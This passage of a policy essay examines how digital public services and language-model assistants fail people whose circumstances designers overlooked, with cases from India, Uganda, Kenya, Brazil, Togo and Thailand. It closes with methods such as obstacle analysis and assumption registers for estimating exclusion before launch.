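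Two studies of opinion surveys found patterns that fit this explanation. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports larger prediction errors in poorer and less connected countries. Income per head accounted for between 11% and 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) used survey answers from about 64,000 people and found that income affected life satisfaction more in less developed countries, but all four models predicted about the same effect everywhere. Neither study tested the advice models give, but a model that underestimates how much money matters in poor countries might also underestimate the cost of following its recommendations.

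After this first stage of training, companies adjust a model using ratings of its answers, given by people or by other models. Graders can reward an assumption without noticing it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people who ask about a child's fever can reach a pharmacy. A short answer that sends everyone there is worth 9 out of 10 to those 80 people and 2 to the other 20, so its average value is

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6.

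In a hypothetical case, a short answer that assumes a parent has access to a pharmacy is worth 9 to parents who do and 2 to those who don't. A longer answer that also explains what to do without a pharmacy is worth 8 to everyone. The longer answer serves the whole group better, but a grader who has a pharmacy and imagines a parent like herself will rate the short answer 9 and the longer one 8, so training on her ratings favours the short answer. With these numbers, the longer answer gets the higher average rating only if graders imagine a parent without a pharmacy more than one time in seven.

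### One question with and without stated constraints

In an invented example, a mother writes that her two-year-old has had watery diarrhoea since yesterday and asks what to do. In a second version, she adds that the nearest clinic is three hours' walk away and no shop nearby sells medicine.

| Advice if she gives no circumstances | What it assumes | Advice if she states her circumstances |
|---|---|---|
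| Buy oral rehydration salts from a pharmacy | A pharmacy within reach, and money | Dissolve six level teaspoons of sugar and half a level teaspoon of salt in a litre of clean water |
| See a doctor if she is no better tomorrow | A clinic nearby | Set out at the first warning sign, such as drinking poorly, and keep giving her the solution on the way |
| Call an ambulance if she becomes very drowsy | An emergency number and an ambulance that comes | Arrange today who could carry her or lend a motorbike |

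The sugar and salt make up for a missing product, but the distance to the clinic also changes how soon the mother has to act. If the child needs treatment within four hours of becoming drowsy, her mother has three and three-quarter hours to decide when the clinic is 15 minutes away, but only one hour when it is three hours away.

The adapted advice requires fuel to boil water, and the measurements must be exact because too much salt can harm a small child. A doctor who reads only the first version of the question could reasonably mark the ordinary advice as correct, because noticing the mistake requires comparing the advice with the mother's surroundings.

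Telling a model about a person's circumstances does not always change its answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) describes a model that had access to patients' records but sometimes ignored documented money problems, food shortages or homelessness when it recommended care or diets, though this was one of its less common faults.

Models also differ in how much their answers change with the country described. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models divided a social budget for Spain and for Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost the same budget for both. Claude gave more to pensions than to health in Spain (25.6% against 22.4%), but more to health than to pensions in Germany. Both countries are rich and the task concerned national policy, so these results are only indirect evidence of how models advise households.

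### Tests of advice in different circumstances

The largest recent test with real users, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), found 15,555 conversations about health in the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the safety of each reply twice on a scale from 1 to 7, first using only the recent conversation, then adding a profile of the user's illnesses, habits, family and finances drawn from their earlier conversations.

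Without the profile, 21% to 26% of conversations, depending on the country, had at least one reply that scored 3 or below, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella count as high-risk. Adding the profile raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe, or about 20 of 78 in a typical group of 100, now looked unsafe for that user. Since the net rise was smaller than 20, a few conversations must have changed from unsafe to safe.

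These figures show that the safety of advice depends heavily on a person's circumstances, but they do not measure infrastructure assumptions. A profile might mention an ulcer or a debt but not the distance to a clinic. The second scoring prompt also included an instruction to consider whether the reply was safe for this particular person, which could have made the judge stricter whatever the profile contained. The participants came from an online work platform, so the study left out people who can't get online.

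OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, tests some of these assumptions more directly. It contains 5,000 health conversations, with marking criteria written by 262 doctors who have practised in 60 countries. About a fifth of the conversations belong to a "global health" theme, which tests whether answers suit local diseases, medical practice and resources. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% overall, and the older GPT-4o 32%. Models tended to do worse on global health and on asking for missing context than on recognising emergencies.

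HealthBench helps correct the grading problem, because its criteria can reward an answer for suiting a place with few resources. But it doesn't ask each question twice with only the available resources changed, so its scores can't separate errors caused by assuming a pharmacy is available from errors caused by poor medical knowledge.

*Where Should I Study?* (2025) gave three small open models requests for university advice from simulated students who differed in gender, economic class and nationality. In the basic version of the test, Gemma 7B recommended 96 universities in 22 countries across 6,900 responses, while Llama 3.1 8B recommended 481 universities in 61 countries across 13,176 responses. The difference shows how much a student's options can depend on which model her school has chosen. However, a longer list is not necessarily better for a student who can't afford to leave home,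 and both models are far weaker than current assistants.

### Whether stronger models will ask

Stronger models might solve much of this by working out a user's circumstances or asking about them. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may already have the facts it needs. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the user's history already contained the information needed to avoid most of the harms they documented.

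Newer models did not consistently use it better. In all four countries, the share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and it fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. This doesn't prove that the models became less safe, because people may have asked them harder questions or talked to them for longer. Longer conversations were more likely to be rated high-risk because each conversation received the score of its worst reply. If every reply had an independent 5% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with two replies would have about a 10% chance of that rating, and one with ten replies about 40%. The conversations end in February 2026, so more recent models could behave differently.

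Guessing a person's circumstances from their country or identity also causes errors. An assistant that expects every Kenyan to live far from a hospital, for example, would give poor advice to an accountant in central Nairobi. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite work by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), who analysed more than 1.7 million model outputs while changing only the patient's social and demographic description. These changes altered recommendations about urgency, tests and referrals.

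A model can avoid these guesses by asking the user, but only if it recognises what information is missing. *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (2025) criticises older versions of ChatGPT for making assumptions when they should have asked for clarification. One of its examples is a blood-sugar reading of 25, which is dangerously low in milligrams per decilitre, the unit Americans use, but dangerously high in millimoles per litre, which many other countries use.

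A model can also give advice for each possibility. Graders for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test for Chinese medical models, check whether the model asks for missing information that it needs to judge an emergency and, if it doesn't ask, whether it explains what to do in different situations. They also check whether answers cover common diseases in regions with few resources. For the child with diarrhoea, a short answer with instructions for people with and without a pharmacy would be safer than waiting for a reply from a mother who may run out of data.

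### Learners in Bangladesh and online services in Kenya

In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) report that schoolwork is the most common use of AI chatbots in most countries, particularly low-income ones. They studied conversations with a free chatbot and also found that people used English more than expected where models had handled the local languages poorly. People who couldn't get online, or who gave up because the answers were poor, would be missing from such data or appear only briefly.

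Roy and Roy examine what an AI programming tutor would require of Bengali-speaking learners. They draw on published statistics and earlier research and did not observe learners. In rural Bangladesh, 36.5% of people use the internet, compared with 71.4% in towns. Only 9.2% of households own a computer. A household with one shared smartphone counts as connected, although a student may have to wait for a parent to come home with it. An extra duty on mobile data rose from 3% in the 2016 financial year to 23% in 2024.

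They argue that general-purpose models will explain programming errors in English, which makes learning harder for students who must learn the language and the concept together. This overstates the language barrier, since current assistants can answer in Bengali and some of the weak results cited as evidence come from smaller, older models. Their argument about internet connections is stronger, because more than 60% of rural people could not use even a perfect Bengali tutor if it worked only online and they had no one to help them.

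Kenya's government offers more than 22,000 services through its eCitizen website, including student loans and tax returns. Amol and Wanzare (2026), in *AI for eGovernance*, interviewed six people and held a discussion with eleven others, mostly young users, about four of these services. They found that the main content was in English even when users chose Swahili, and that the designers seemed to expect everyone to own a smartphone.

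Many people pay someone at a cyber café to fill in the forms. A tax support officer estimated that over half of the tax site's traffic came from such cafés. One first-time loan applicant went to a café because the forms were too long and complex to complete on a phone. Staff rushing through busy periods made mistakes that led some students to lose their funding. Attendants also filed tax returns reporting no income for people who should have claimed an exemption. The website's records would show these forms as completed, just as Brazil's benefits agency recorded the mistaken answers of parents claiming for their children.

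Amol and Wanzare propose using AI to translate and simplify the forms and to read them aloud, but they did not test this. The participants also suggested free access through USSD, the type of text menu Togo used for its emergency payments. Translation would help people who have smartphones but struggle with official English, while USSD would help people without smartphones, though long forms would be hard to fit into a text menu. The sample was 17 people, chosen partly because they were easy to reach, so the study can't establish how common these problems are. Everyone interviewed as a user had already managed to use at least one of the services.

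### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave a language model to clinicians instead of patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. It runs inside the electronic records the clinicians already use and checks their notes at set points in a visit. A green light means it has found no problem, yellow marks something to consider, and red marks a possible safety problem that the clinician must look at before continuing. Penda adapted the tool's instructions to Kenyan guidelines and local diseases.

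*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no statistically significant difference in how many patients later said they were not feeling better.

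A clinician who knew the clinic and its surroundings could reject advice that didn't fit, so the tool did not depend on a patient mentioning that a medicine was unavailable or that she couldn't pay for a test. Penda also worked hard to train staff and encourage them to use the tool, so another clinic might not get the same results by installing the software alone. Patients still had to reach a clinic with electronic records and an internet connection.

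Fitting a model to local practice can also preserve the effects of shortages. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a system that learns which drugs local doctors prescribe. Those choices reflect what is available and affordable as well as medical judgment. The system may therefore avoid drugs that patients can't get, but it could keep avoiding a better drug after the local pharmacy starts to stock it. It also flags uncertain cases for specialist review, which helps only if a specialist has time.

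### Text messages, voice and offline models

A charity or ministry can connect a model to a text-message or voice line, so that only the organisation needs an account, a payment card and a reliable connection. In *Next-Billion AI Index*, Rawat, He and colleagues (2026) list such services among the common adaptations for places with poor infrastructure. The index rates AI systems on ten conditions for useful deployment, including affordability and whether they can run under local constraints. They tested the idea in interviews with eleven founders, developers and other practitioners, who stressed cost, usability, reliability and trust. Those interviews can help a developer plan a service but can't show whether its intended users would find it useful.

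Text messages leave little room for the conditional advice an assistant may need to give when it doesn't know the user's circumstances. A message in English or Swahili holds 160 characters, or 153 if it is part of a longer text. In Bengali script the limits are 70 and 67. A 600-character answer therefore takes four messages in English and nine in Bengali. If the user pays for each message, every question the assistant asks about her circumstances also costs her money.

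Voice assistants help people who can't read, but they have to recognise the caller's language and accent over a poor line. A woman calling on a shared phone may be unable to ask about contraception or violence without being overheard. Callers also can't easily go back to check a measurement, so spoken instructions for making rehydration solution would need to be short and repeated.

Offline models remove the need for a connection once someone has installed them. They have to be small enough for the device, however. A model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, needs about 1.5 GB of memory if each parameter takes up half a byte:

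3,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 GB.

Running a language model on a 2 GB phone can leave too little memory for the rest of the software. The largest assistants avoid this limit by running in data centres. An offline health assistant also needs electricity, and somebody has to update it when treatment guidelines change.

*Aletheia* (2026) describes an offline assistant of this size that suggests possible diagnoses to health workers in Uganda. Training on African clinical cases substantially improved its performance on similar cases. Its developers were still evaluating it with clinicians at Soroti University and planned a larger study with at least 500 patient cases from hospitals and health centres in eastern Uganda.

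## What the cases share and where they differ

India has two rows in this comparison because the missing links in Jharkhand's records and the failed scans nationwide are different problems.

| Case | Prerequisite | Who lacked it | Evidence that could have shown this before launch | Override | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jharkhand ration shops | Aadhaar number linked to the ration card | Almost a quarter of households, often poorer ones | The state's own ration records | None that worked, though some dealers ignored the machine | Campaigners and economists |
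| Aadhaar checks nationwide | A readable fingerprint, or a face check the person can complete | Manual labourers, older people, many blind people | Trials with these groups | Required by law, unevenly offered | Cardholders and their advocates |
| National ID in Uganda and Kenya | A card with correct details | Up to a third of Ugandan adults, and some Kenyan minorities | Counts of cards set against the adult population | Only what clinic staff improvised | Rights groups |
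| Brazilian benefits | Form answers and records that fit the script | Children with adult helpers, rural workers, foreign pensioners | Trial claims by real applicants | Staff review on paper, none for unlocking loans | Government auditors and a prosecutor |
| Togo's emergency payments | A voter card and a SIM card with a call history | People without phones, including about a quarter of rural households | A 2018–19 household survey | None for people without a phone | The researchers who built the model |
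| Thai eye screening | A clear photograph and a fast connection | Patients at poorly equipped clinics | Tests on dimmed pictures, visits to clinics | Referral elsewhere, later a specialist's review | Google's own researchers |
| Language-model assistants | An account, and often a pharmacy or clinic within reach | People in unlisted countries or far from services | The same question asked with different circumstances | Users can describe their situation | Academics and the companies |

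In Jharkhand, Uganda and Togo, officials could have found the problem in existing government records or surveys. The eye-screening model and the language-model assistants needed trials in realistic conditions, because no register lists which clinics have bright rooms or which parents live far from a pharmacy. Brazil had both sorts of problem. Anyone could have learned from the constitution that foreigners are not on the electoral register, but it probably took a real form to show that an adult applying for a child might think "you" meant the adult.

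The people who lacked the prerequisite were mostly poor, old or rural. Brazil's foreign pensioners, who had a steady income, were an exception. They lost access because of their nationality. A team that tested the system only with low-income Brazilians would have missed them.

Outsiders found most of the problems in India and Uganda. In Togo and Thailand, researchers who worked on the systems measured and published the failures. Published cases probably overrepresent gaps that lasted, because a gap that the system's owner notices and fixes within a week leaves little to study. The table also omits Andhra Pradesh's Smartcards, because researchers found no evidence that they excluded anyone.

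### Oversight or policy choice

On one view, these exclusions are gaps that the designers didn't know about and would have fixed if they had. The best evidence is that some exclusions gained the system's owner nothing. Google wanted clinics to use its model, so it had no reason to want the model to reject photographs taken in bright rooms. A government that wanted to deny pensions to orphans would be unlikely to do it through an ambiguous pronoun.

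Much of the case for this view comes from Alston's (2019) *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, written for the UN about digital welfare. He writes that system builders often assume, without justification, that people have a credit history and readable fingerprints and can get and upload official documents. He connects these errors to who the builders are, mostly well-off white men from rich countries, and to how seldom they involve the people who will use the system. That explanation fits a Californian company better than the government of Jharkhand, although senior Indian officials may also know little about the life of a widow with an unlinked card.

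But Alston is better known for the opposing view, that exclusion is often a known and accepted consequence of saving money or stopping fraud. He observes that governments have often digitised welfare while cutting its budget, narrowing eligibility and toughening sanctions. He argues that they impose conditions on poor people that nobody would accept if a pilot involved the better-off. A UN press release carried by Statewatch (2019) goes further, stating that "all too often the real motives" include slashing welfare spending and generating private profit.

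Officials can use a document requirement to keep out people whom the law would admit. *Administrative Burden* (Herd and Moynihan, 2018) gives an example from the 1930s, when the United States had an annual quota of about 26,000 immigrants from Germany. About two-thirds of the quota went unused between 1932 and 1938, while Jews were trying to leave Germany. No American law barred them, but applicants needed a police dossier, two certified copies of a birth certificate and proof that they could support themselves. They had to get many of these papers from the government that was persecuting them. The State Department had told its consuls in 1930 to issue visas for no more than 10% of the quota, and it would not waive the documents.

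Herd and Moynihan also count failure to act as a choice, and give the American tax return as an example. The tax authority already holds enough data to fill in the forms of an estimated 40% of taxpayers, and California successfully tried pre-filling returns. The maker of TurboTax, a paid tax preparation program, lobbied against extending the scheme. People kept filling in forms even though officials knew of an easier way.

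Neither Alston nor Herd and Moynihan claim that every exclusion is deliberate. Herd and Moynihan accept that people who impose burdens sometimes don't understand the consequences, and that governments can lack the capacity to do better. The Obama administration badly wanted people to buy health insurance through its new website, but the launch was a disaster. The two views differ mainly over how often exclusion is deliberate, and neither source is enough to settle that. Alston drew on about 60 submissions and chose to focus on risks, while Herd and Moynihan focus on burdens they consider hard to justify.

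They do offer a useful way to judge a burden, by counting how many eligible people lose out for each fraud it prevents. They suggest that one might be tolerable, but ten or a hundred probably would not be. Of the cancelled ration cards that researchers traced in Jharkhand, about seven belonged to real households for each false one, though a few of those households may not have qualified.

Herd and Moynihan think it fair to conclude that a burden's real purpose is to limit access if it has no tangible connection with its stated purpose. This seems too quick. A fingerprint check can't stop a dealer from handing over too little rice, but the officials who ordered it may have believed that fake cards were the main problem.

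### The test of what happens after notice

An owner who doesn't know that a system excludes people behaves the same way as one who knows and accepts it. Telling them about the exclusion gives only the first a reason to change the system.

Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. Within a year of being told, 70% of owners who had overlooked the problem fix it, compared with 20% of those who had accepted it. If a year passes without a fix, the probability that the owner had accepted the exclusion is

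0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%.

Suppose instead that the owners who overlooked the problem are short of staff and money, so only 30% of them manage a fix. The same calculation then gives 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%, so the year of inaction is almost no evidence either way. The test is therefore most informative when a remedy was cheap and the warning reached someone who could order it. It is also better evidence of why an exclusion continued than of why it began.

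### Gaps that their owners tried to close

The Thai eye screening case is the clearest example of an oversight. The team deliberately set a cautious threshold for photograph quality but overlooked how it would affect patients in a badly lit clinic. When fieldworkers found that rejected photographs were sending patients on long journeys, the team changed the rules during the trial so that a specialist looked at the photograph first. The change was cheap, and the company had good reason to want the clinics to keep using its model.

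Alston reports a more expensive reversal in Sweden, where the national employment service had to undo a complex digital system in 2018 after problems that had probably made as many as 15% of its decisions wrong.

The infrastructure assumptions in language models' advice also seem to be an oversight. OpenAI has begun to test for them in HealthBench, although a benchmark doesn't show how far the advice has improved.

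### Exclusions chosen in advance

The companies' lists of supported countries are deliberate choices, since the companies publish and enforce them. The phone and identity checks are also deliberate, and the companies defend them as protection against abuse.

Togo's phone requirement was also a decision, and a defensible one in a pandemic. Household surveys had already shown that many rural people had no phone. The researchers later advised adding manual enrolment, but that isn't evidence of what the government would have done with more time.

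Kenya chose to make services depend on registration. Alston describes how, in 2019, the High Court let Huduma Namba registration continue only if it was voluntary and services were not conditional on it. Nearly two-thirds of the population registered, and the government was reportedly threatening to withdraw benefits and the vote from everyone else. The court had ruled on exactly this point, so the government could not plausibly have acted out of ignorance. The extra vetting of Kenyan Somalis and other minorities was also deliberate.

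### Gaps that became decisions

The dates in Jharkhand show how an oversight can turn into a decision. On 27 March 2017 the chief secretary, Raj Bala Verma, told district officials to treat unlinked ration cards as invalid. Nine days later the state's food minister, Saryu Roy, wrote to the senior official in his department to ask what the order was based on. He told Newslaundry (2017) that he was still waiting for an answer that autumn. In a statement quoted by The Wire, he described his letter more strongly, as an order that no card should be deleted for being unlinked.

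In both accounts, the department had a written objection from its own minister more than three months before officials deleted the ration card of Santoshi Kumari's family on 22 July. According to the state's version, given to parliament in Rajya Sabha (2017), her mother's Aadhaar card reached the ration shop in August, the month before Santoshi died.

Scroll.in reported that Roy cancelled the instruction in October and said people could show any government-approved identity document. He blamed the deletions on "confusion". The economist Jean Drèze replied that campaigners had warned for more than a year that fingerprint checks were unsuitable for rural Jharkhand.

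The state then told dealers to keep a register for people the machine could not serve. An opinion article in The Wire calls this practice "virtually non-existent". It also reports that on 5 February, apparently in 2019, the state made linking compulsory again. National rules entitled a whole family to its grain if one member had a linked number, but about 6.9 million of the 26.2 million people on Jharkhand's ration cards were still unlinked. The lack of an override may have been an oversight in 2016, but by 2019, after a well-publicised death and with a quarter of people still unlinked, it was the state's decision.

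Kuruva and Buddha, writing in IDR, call such outcomes "not accidental". They seem to mean that the same failures recur wherever designers put control before access. Such failures can be predictable without anyone having wanted them, at least until the first ones are reported.

Uganda followed a similar course. Careless registration probably caused the wrong birth dates on older people's cards. But in 2022 the government said that tens of thousands of older people would miss the grant, and it then defended the card requirement in court. A shortage of staff could explain why corrections were slow, but not why the government refused other proof of age, which the pilot had accepted. The government could also act quickly, as it did when it dropped the card requirement for Covid-19 vaccination.

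INSS, the Brazilian benefits agency, is harder to classify. The 2023 audit by CGU, the federal comptroller, found that no governance body had helped decide how much risk to accept from automatic decisions, and that INSS had few people to develop and monitor the scenarios. So in 2022 nobody with the authority to accept wrongful refusals had formally done so. After the audit, INSS reworded the confusing maternity question but kept the automatic refusal attached to it. Folhapress reported that INSS also planned a pilot programme in 2025 to review automatic decisions, both grants and refusals.

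More recent figures suggest that INSS cared more about speed than about cutting benefits. O Popular (2026) reports on a drive to clear the queue of claims before the elections. Average monthly refusals rose from 401,500 in 2021 to 668,600 in the first five months of 2026, while grants rose from 396,300 to 683,800. Refusals made up about 50% of decisions in 2021 and 49% in 2026. If INSS had been refusing more people to save money, that share should have risen. But if the same proportion of refusals are wrong, 267,000 more refusals a month still means many more people wrongly turned away.

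The exclusion of foreign pensioners began as an oversight by INSS and became a decision. INSS had planned alternatives to the electoral face match, but they stalled. When the prosecutor asked about the problem, INSS argued against a manual route because of the risk of fraud. That may be a legitimate reason, but a manual route needed no new software, so a lack of technical capacity can't explain why there wasn't one.

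The federal audit court's June 2026 order on pensions that are too small will provide another test. The order aims to ensure that claimants receive the most advantageous benefit, according to Brasil 247's *TCU determina que INSS adapte sistema de concessão automática de benefícios* (2026). Andrade (2026) reports in *Maioria das aposentadorias já é negada de forma automática* that the order binds the pensions ministry and Dataprev, the state technology company, as well as INSS. If the changes don't appear, it will matter which of the three could have made them.

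The case of Aadhaar's face check is still undecided. Making a camera usable without sight is technically difficult, so the lack of a solution after earlier court orders is weaker evidence of indifference than Jharkhand's unused registers. Offering blind people another way to prove their identity would be much easier, so technical difficulty would be a weak excuse if officials didn't do that either.

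### What developers can do

When an exclusion is an oversight, most of the effort goes into finding it, because an owner who wants the service to reach people will usually listen, as the Thai trial showed. If the owner has already accepted the exclusion, pointing it out achieves much less, and someone needs the power to delay the launch or insist on an override.

Roy's letter shows how much power that can take. He was the minister responsible for rations, and by his own account his department didn't answer him. In many agencies, people may not get a chance to object. Alston learned of ministers who made crucial decisions to go digital without consultation, and of officials who treated the change as purely administrative. Herd and Moynihan want public managers to assess burdens regularly and lean towards reducing them, but a professional norm won't help much if those managers can't stop anything.

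Before launch, a developer can ask the owner in writing how many entitled people the check may turn away, and who can suspend it if it turns away more. This gives an owner who had not considered the question a chance to do so while changes are still easy to make. If the owner knows the number and goes ahead, there is a record of who made that decision. A contractor could also make delivery conditional on a working manual route, though a government can always hire a less demanding contractor.

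Alston recommends that welfare systems always have a genuine non-digital option, which would help people whether their exclusion was an oversight or a choice. Without one, staff sometimes find ways around the system. Alston reports that caseworkers in Ontario resorted to subterfuge to make a new benefits system treat claimants fairly, much as some Jharkhand dealers gave grain to people the machine had rejected. These workarounds help the people being served but can hide the fault from managers, to whom the system appears to work. An official override should therefore record each use and the reason for it.

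## Finding the assumptions before launch

A team can estimate how many entitled people a new service will turn away before anyone has used it. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Trace everything a person has to do to get the service, and write each prerequisite as a statement that someone could test.
2. Negate each statement and list the people for whom the negation is true.
3. Use household surveys or existing records to estimate what share of entitled people they are.
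4. For each reference register, ask who can't be in it, whether by law or by circumstance.
5. Try the service on slow networks and cheap phones, in poor light, on shared devices and with documents the designers didn't list.

### Prerequisites that someone can test

"Applicants have a phone" is too vague to test because the answer depends heavily on whether a shared phone counts, as it did in Togo. "The applicant can read a text message sent to the number on her file within ten minutes" is better because someone can pick 100 files at random, call the numbers and ask who answers.

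The trace should also cover what happens away from the screen. A flow chart of the software would probably have left out the Thai patients' journeys to a specialist and the adults who filled in Brazilian forms for children.

### Obstacle analysis

Once the prerequisites are on paper, the team can look for ways each one might fail. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), give a formal method for this. They define an obstacle O to a goal G by two conditions, where Dom stands for the known facts about the setting:

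{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

{O, Dom} ⊭ false

The first condition means that, given the facts, the goal must fail if O happens. The second means that O doesn't contradict the facts, so it could happen.

Suppose a winter fuel payment scheme sends applicants a code by text message, and the goal is that every applicant can enter the code within ten minutes. A possible obstacle is that an applicant's registered number belongs to her son in another town. This prevents the goal only if the son doesn't pass the code on in time. If the team writes that assumption down, someone may object that many sons would ring their mothers, and the team then knows it needs to find out how often that happens within ten minutes.

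The second condition saves time on impossible cases, but it is risky when a supposed fact is wrong. If Kenyan officials had listed "everyone in the refugee register is a foreigner" as a fact, the obstacle "a citizen's fingerprints match the refugee register" would have contradicted it. The analysis would then have discarded the problem that kept some Kenyan Somalis from getting an ID.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also define when a list of obstacles is complete. If none of the obstacles occurs, the goal must follow from the known facts:

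{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with the airliner whose software prevented reverse thrust because its wheels weren't turning. Three obstacles could defeat the assumption that a plane moving along a runway has turning wheels: the wheels might not be out, they might be blocked, or the plane might be aquaplaning. The list is complete only if the engineers know that wheels always turn when none of these happens. If they are wrong about that, the list will pass the test even though a fourth cause is missing. Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that completeness depends on what is known about the domain. A team whose members all have their own phones can produce a list that seems complete to them but leaves out the widow's situation.

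They recommend looking for obstacles to goals that are small enough to assign to one person, device or program. It is easy to think of an obstacle to "the applicant's son forwards the code", such as the son being at work with his phone off, but "the payment reaches every pensioner" is too broad to suggest much. Their own examples include a meeting scheduler that fails for people who don't check their email regularly.

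The team can try to prevent each obstacle, give the task to someone else, relax the goal or limit the damage. In the widow's case, the pension office could confirm phone numbers in advance, a post office clerk could check her identity, the code could last a day, or the office could pay first and check later. A later paper, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, describes the method as identifying, assessing and resolving such conditions. Assessment is essential for a public service because an obstacle that affects ten people calls for a different response from one that affects ten thousand.

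### Counting the people affected

A household survey helps only if its question matches what the service requires and its sample matches the people entitled to the service. National phone ownership is a poor guide to phone ownership among widows over 70. When no existing survey fits, a small new one may be enough. If 72 of 400 randomly chosen pensioners (18%) can't read messages sent to the number on their file, the true share is probably between 14% and 22%. Interviewers would have to visit in person, since a telephone survey can't reach people without phones.

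A system can fail many people even if no one in a small test sample is affected. If 300 people all pass a test, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no failures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 200,000 people are entitled to use the system, a 1% failure rate would affect 2,000 of them.

The number of people who lack a prerequisite is also not the number who lose the service. A rough estimate of the loss is

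share who lack it × chance that lacking it costs them the service.

Jharkhand shows why the second factor matters. Before the results came out, people worried most about mobile signals. Suppose that 40% of households lost the signal in a given month, but only 1% of those never got through. That would add 0.4 percentage points to the share of households receiving nothing. The 23% of households with unlinked cards actually added about 2.3 points, because coming back another day doesn't link a card. A team that ranked problems by how often people mentioned them could have spent its whole budget on improving the signal.

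### Who can't be in the register

Every register was built for some purpose, so its rules are a good place to start looking for assumptions. A register built for elections will leave out people who can't vote, as happened to foreign pensioners in Brazil.

The personal circumstances that keep people out of a register are harder to look up. Someone may never have needed the service that would have created a record of them, like the Togolese applicants whose new SIM cards had no call history. The team should also ask who might be in the register with wrong details, as many older Ugandans were, or for an unexpected reason, like the Kenyan families who registered as refugees.

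### Tests in poor conditions

Many problems don't show up on the designers' own equipment. Suppose an app has users upload a 5-megabyte photograph, which is 40 megabits. Over an office connection of 50 megabits a second, the upload takes less than a second. At 0.1 megabits a second, it takes 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. If the connection drops near the end and the upload has to start over, the two attempts together will exceed a ten-minute limit.

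Some problems may also appear only when conditions combine. For example, a slow network may be tolerable until the user has to return a borrowed phone. Five conditions, each either good or bad, produce 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Six well-chosen runs can test every pair of settings, but they can miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions are bad at once.

The right tests depend on the service. Testers of Brazil's pension forms, for example, could have attached a marriage certificate under "other documents". Such tests show what breaks, but the team still needs survey figures to estimate how many people each failure will affect.

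### A register of assumptions

The team can record its findings in a register of assumptions, a table that lists each prerequisite and the team's decision about it. The example below covers the fuel payment. It assumes that 200,000 people are entitled to the payment, and all its figures are invented.

| Prerequisite | Who lacks it | Share and number | Source of the figure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
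| The population register has her correct date of birth | People whose date a clerk guessed | 2% (4,000) | Comparison with pension records | Accept the pension record as proof of age |
| The phone number on her file reaches a phone she can use | People whose number is old or belongs to a relative | 18% (36,000) | Visits to 400 pensioners | Let post office clerks check identity instead |
| She can enter the code within ten minutes | People with a weak signal or a borrowed phone | 9% (18,000) | The same visits, plus slow-network tests | Make the code last 24 hours |
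| She can use a phone with a camera | People with basic phones or none | 30% (60,000) | Household survey of people over 65 | Drop the photograph and pay only into the account that receives her pension |
| Her face matches the stored photograph | People with old photographs, some blind people | 4% (8,000) | Trial matches with volunteers | Drop the photograph, as above |
| She hears about the payment before the deadline | Unknown | Unknown | None | Don't set a deadline until interviewers have asked |

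The five known shares add up to 63%, and the largest is 30%. As in Togo, the total depends on how far the gaps overlap, so between 60,000 and 126,000 people couldn't complete the original application alone.

The table also helps the team decide what to fix first. Dropping the photograph removes two rows and leaves between 36,000 and 58,000 people who need help. Correcting every phone number but keeping the photograph would leave between 60,000 and 90,000. Dropping the photograph is therefore the better first fix, however the gaps overlap, if the state can safely do without it. Paying into an existing pension account reduces the risk, since an impostor who applied in the widow's name would only send her the money.

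But that fix works only if the widow has an account and controls it, so the team has to add a row for this requirement and go through the same steps again. Jharkhand's fallback for failed fingerprints, a code sent to a linked phone, would probably not have passed this check.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how much staff time the manual route needs. If a clerk takes 20 minutes over each application, helping 36,000 to 58,000 people takes roughly 12,000 to 19,000 hours. If each clerk works 400 hours over the three winter months, the work requires 30 to 48 clerks. If the budget covers only five, they can help about 6,000 people.

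### Interviews with people who don't use the service

Interviews are the best way to find obstacles that nobody in the office has imagined. Before launch, nobody has had the chance to give up on the new service, so interviewers need to find people who have given up on similar ones. Post office clerks, ration dealers and village leaders often know who these people are. Recruiting through a website would miss those who have trouble getting online.

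A few interviews can find a common obstacle but may miss a rare one. If an obstacle affects 10% of non-users, 15 interviews with randomly chosen non-users have a 79% chance of including someone it affects (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If it affects 2%, the chance is only 26%. Interviews are therefore better for finding obstacles than for estimating how many people each one affects.

### Users simulated by language models

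Developers increasingly test services with simulated users. They give a language model the profile of a person, such as a 73-year-old widow who shares a phone, and have it answer a survey or talk to the system. This is much cheaper than visiting villages. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that simulated users can help with early drafts but can't replace the visits.

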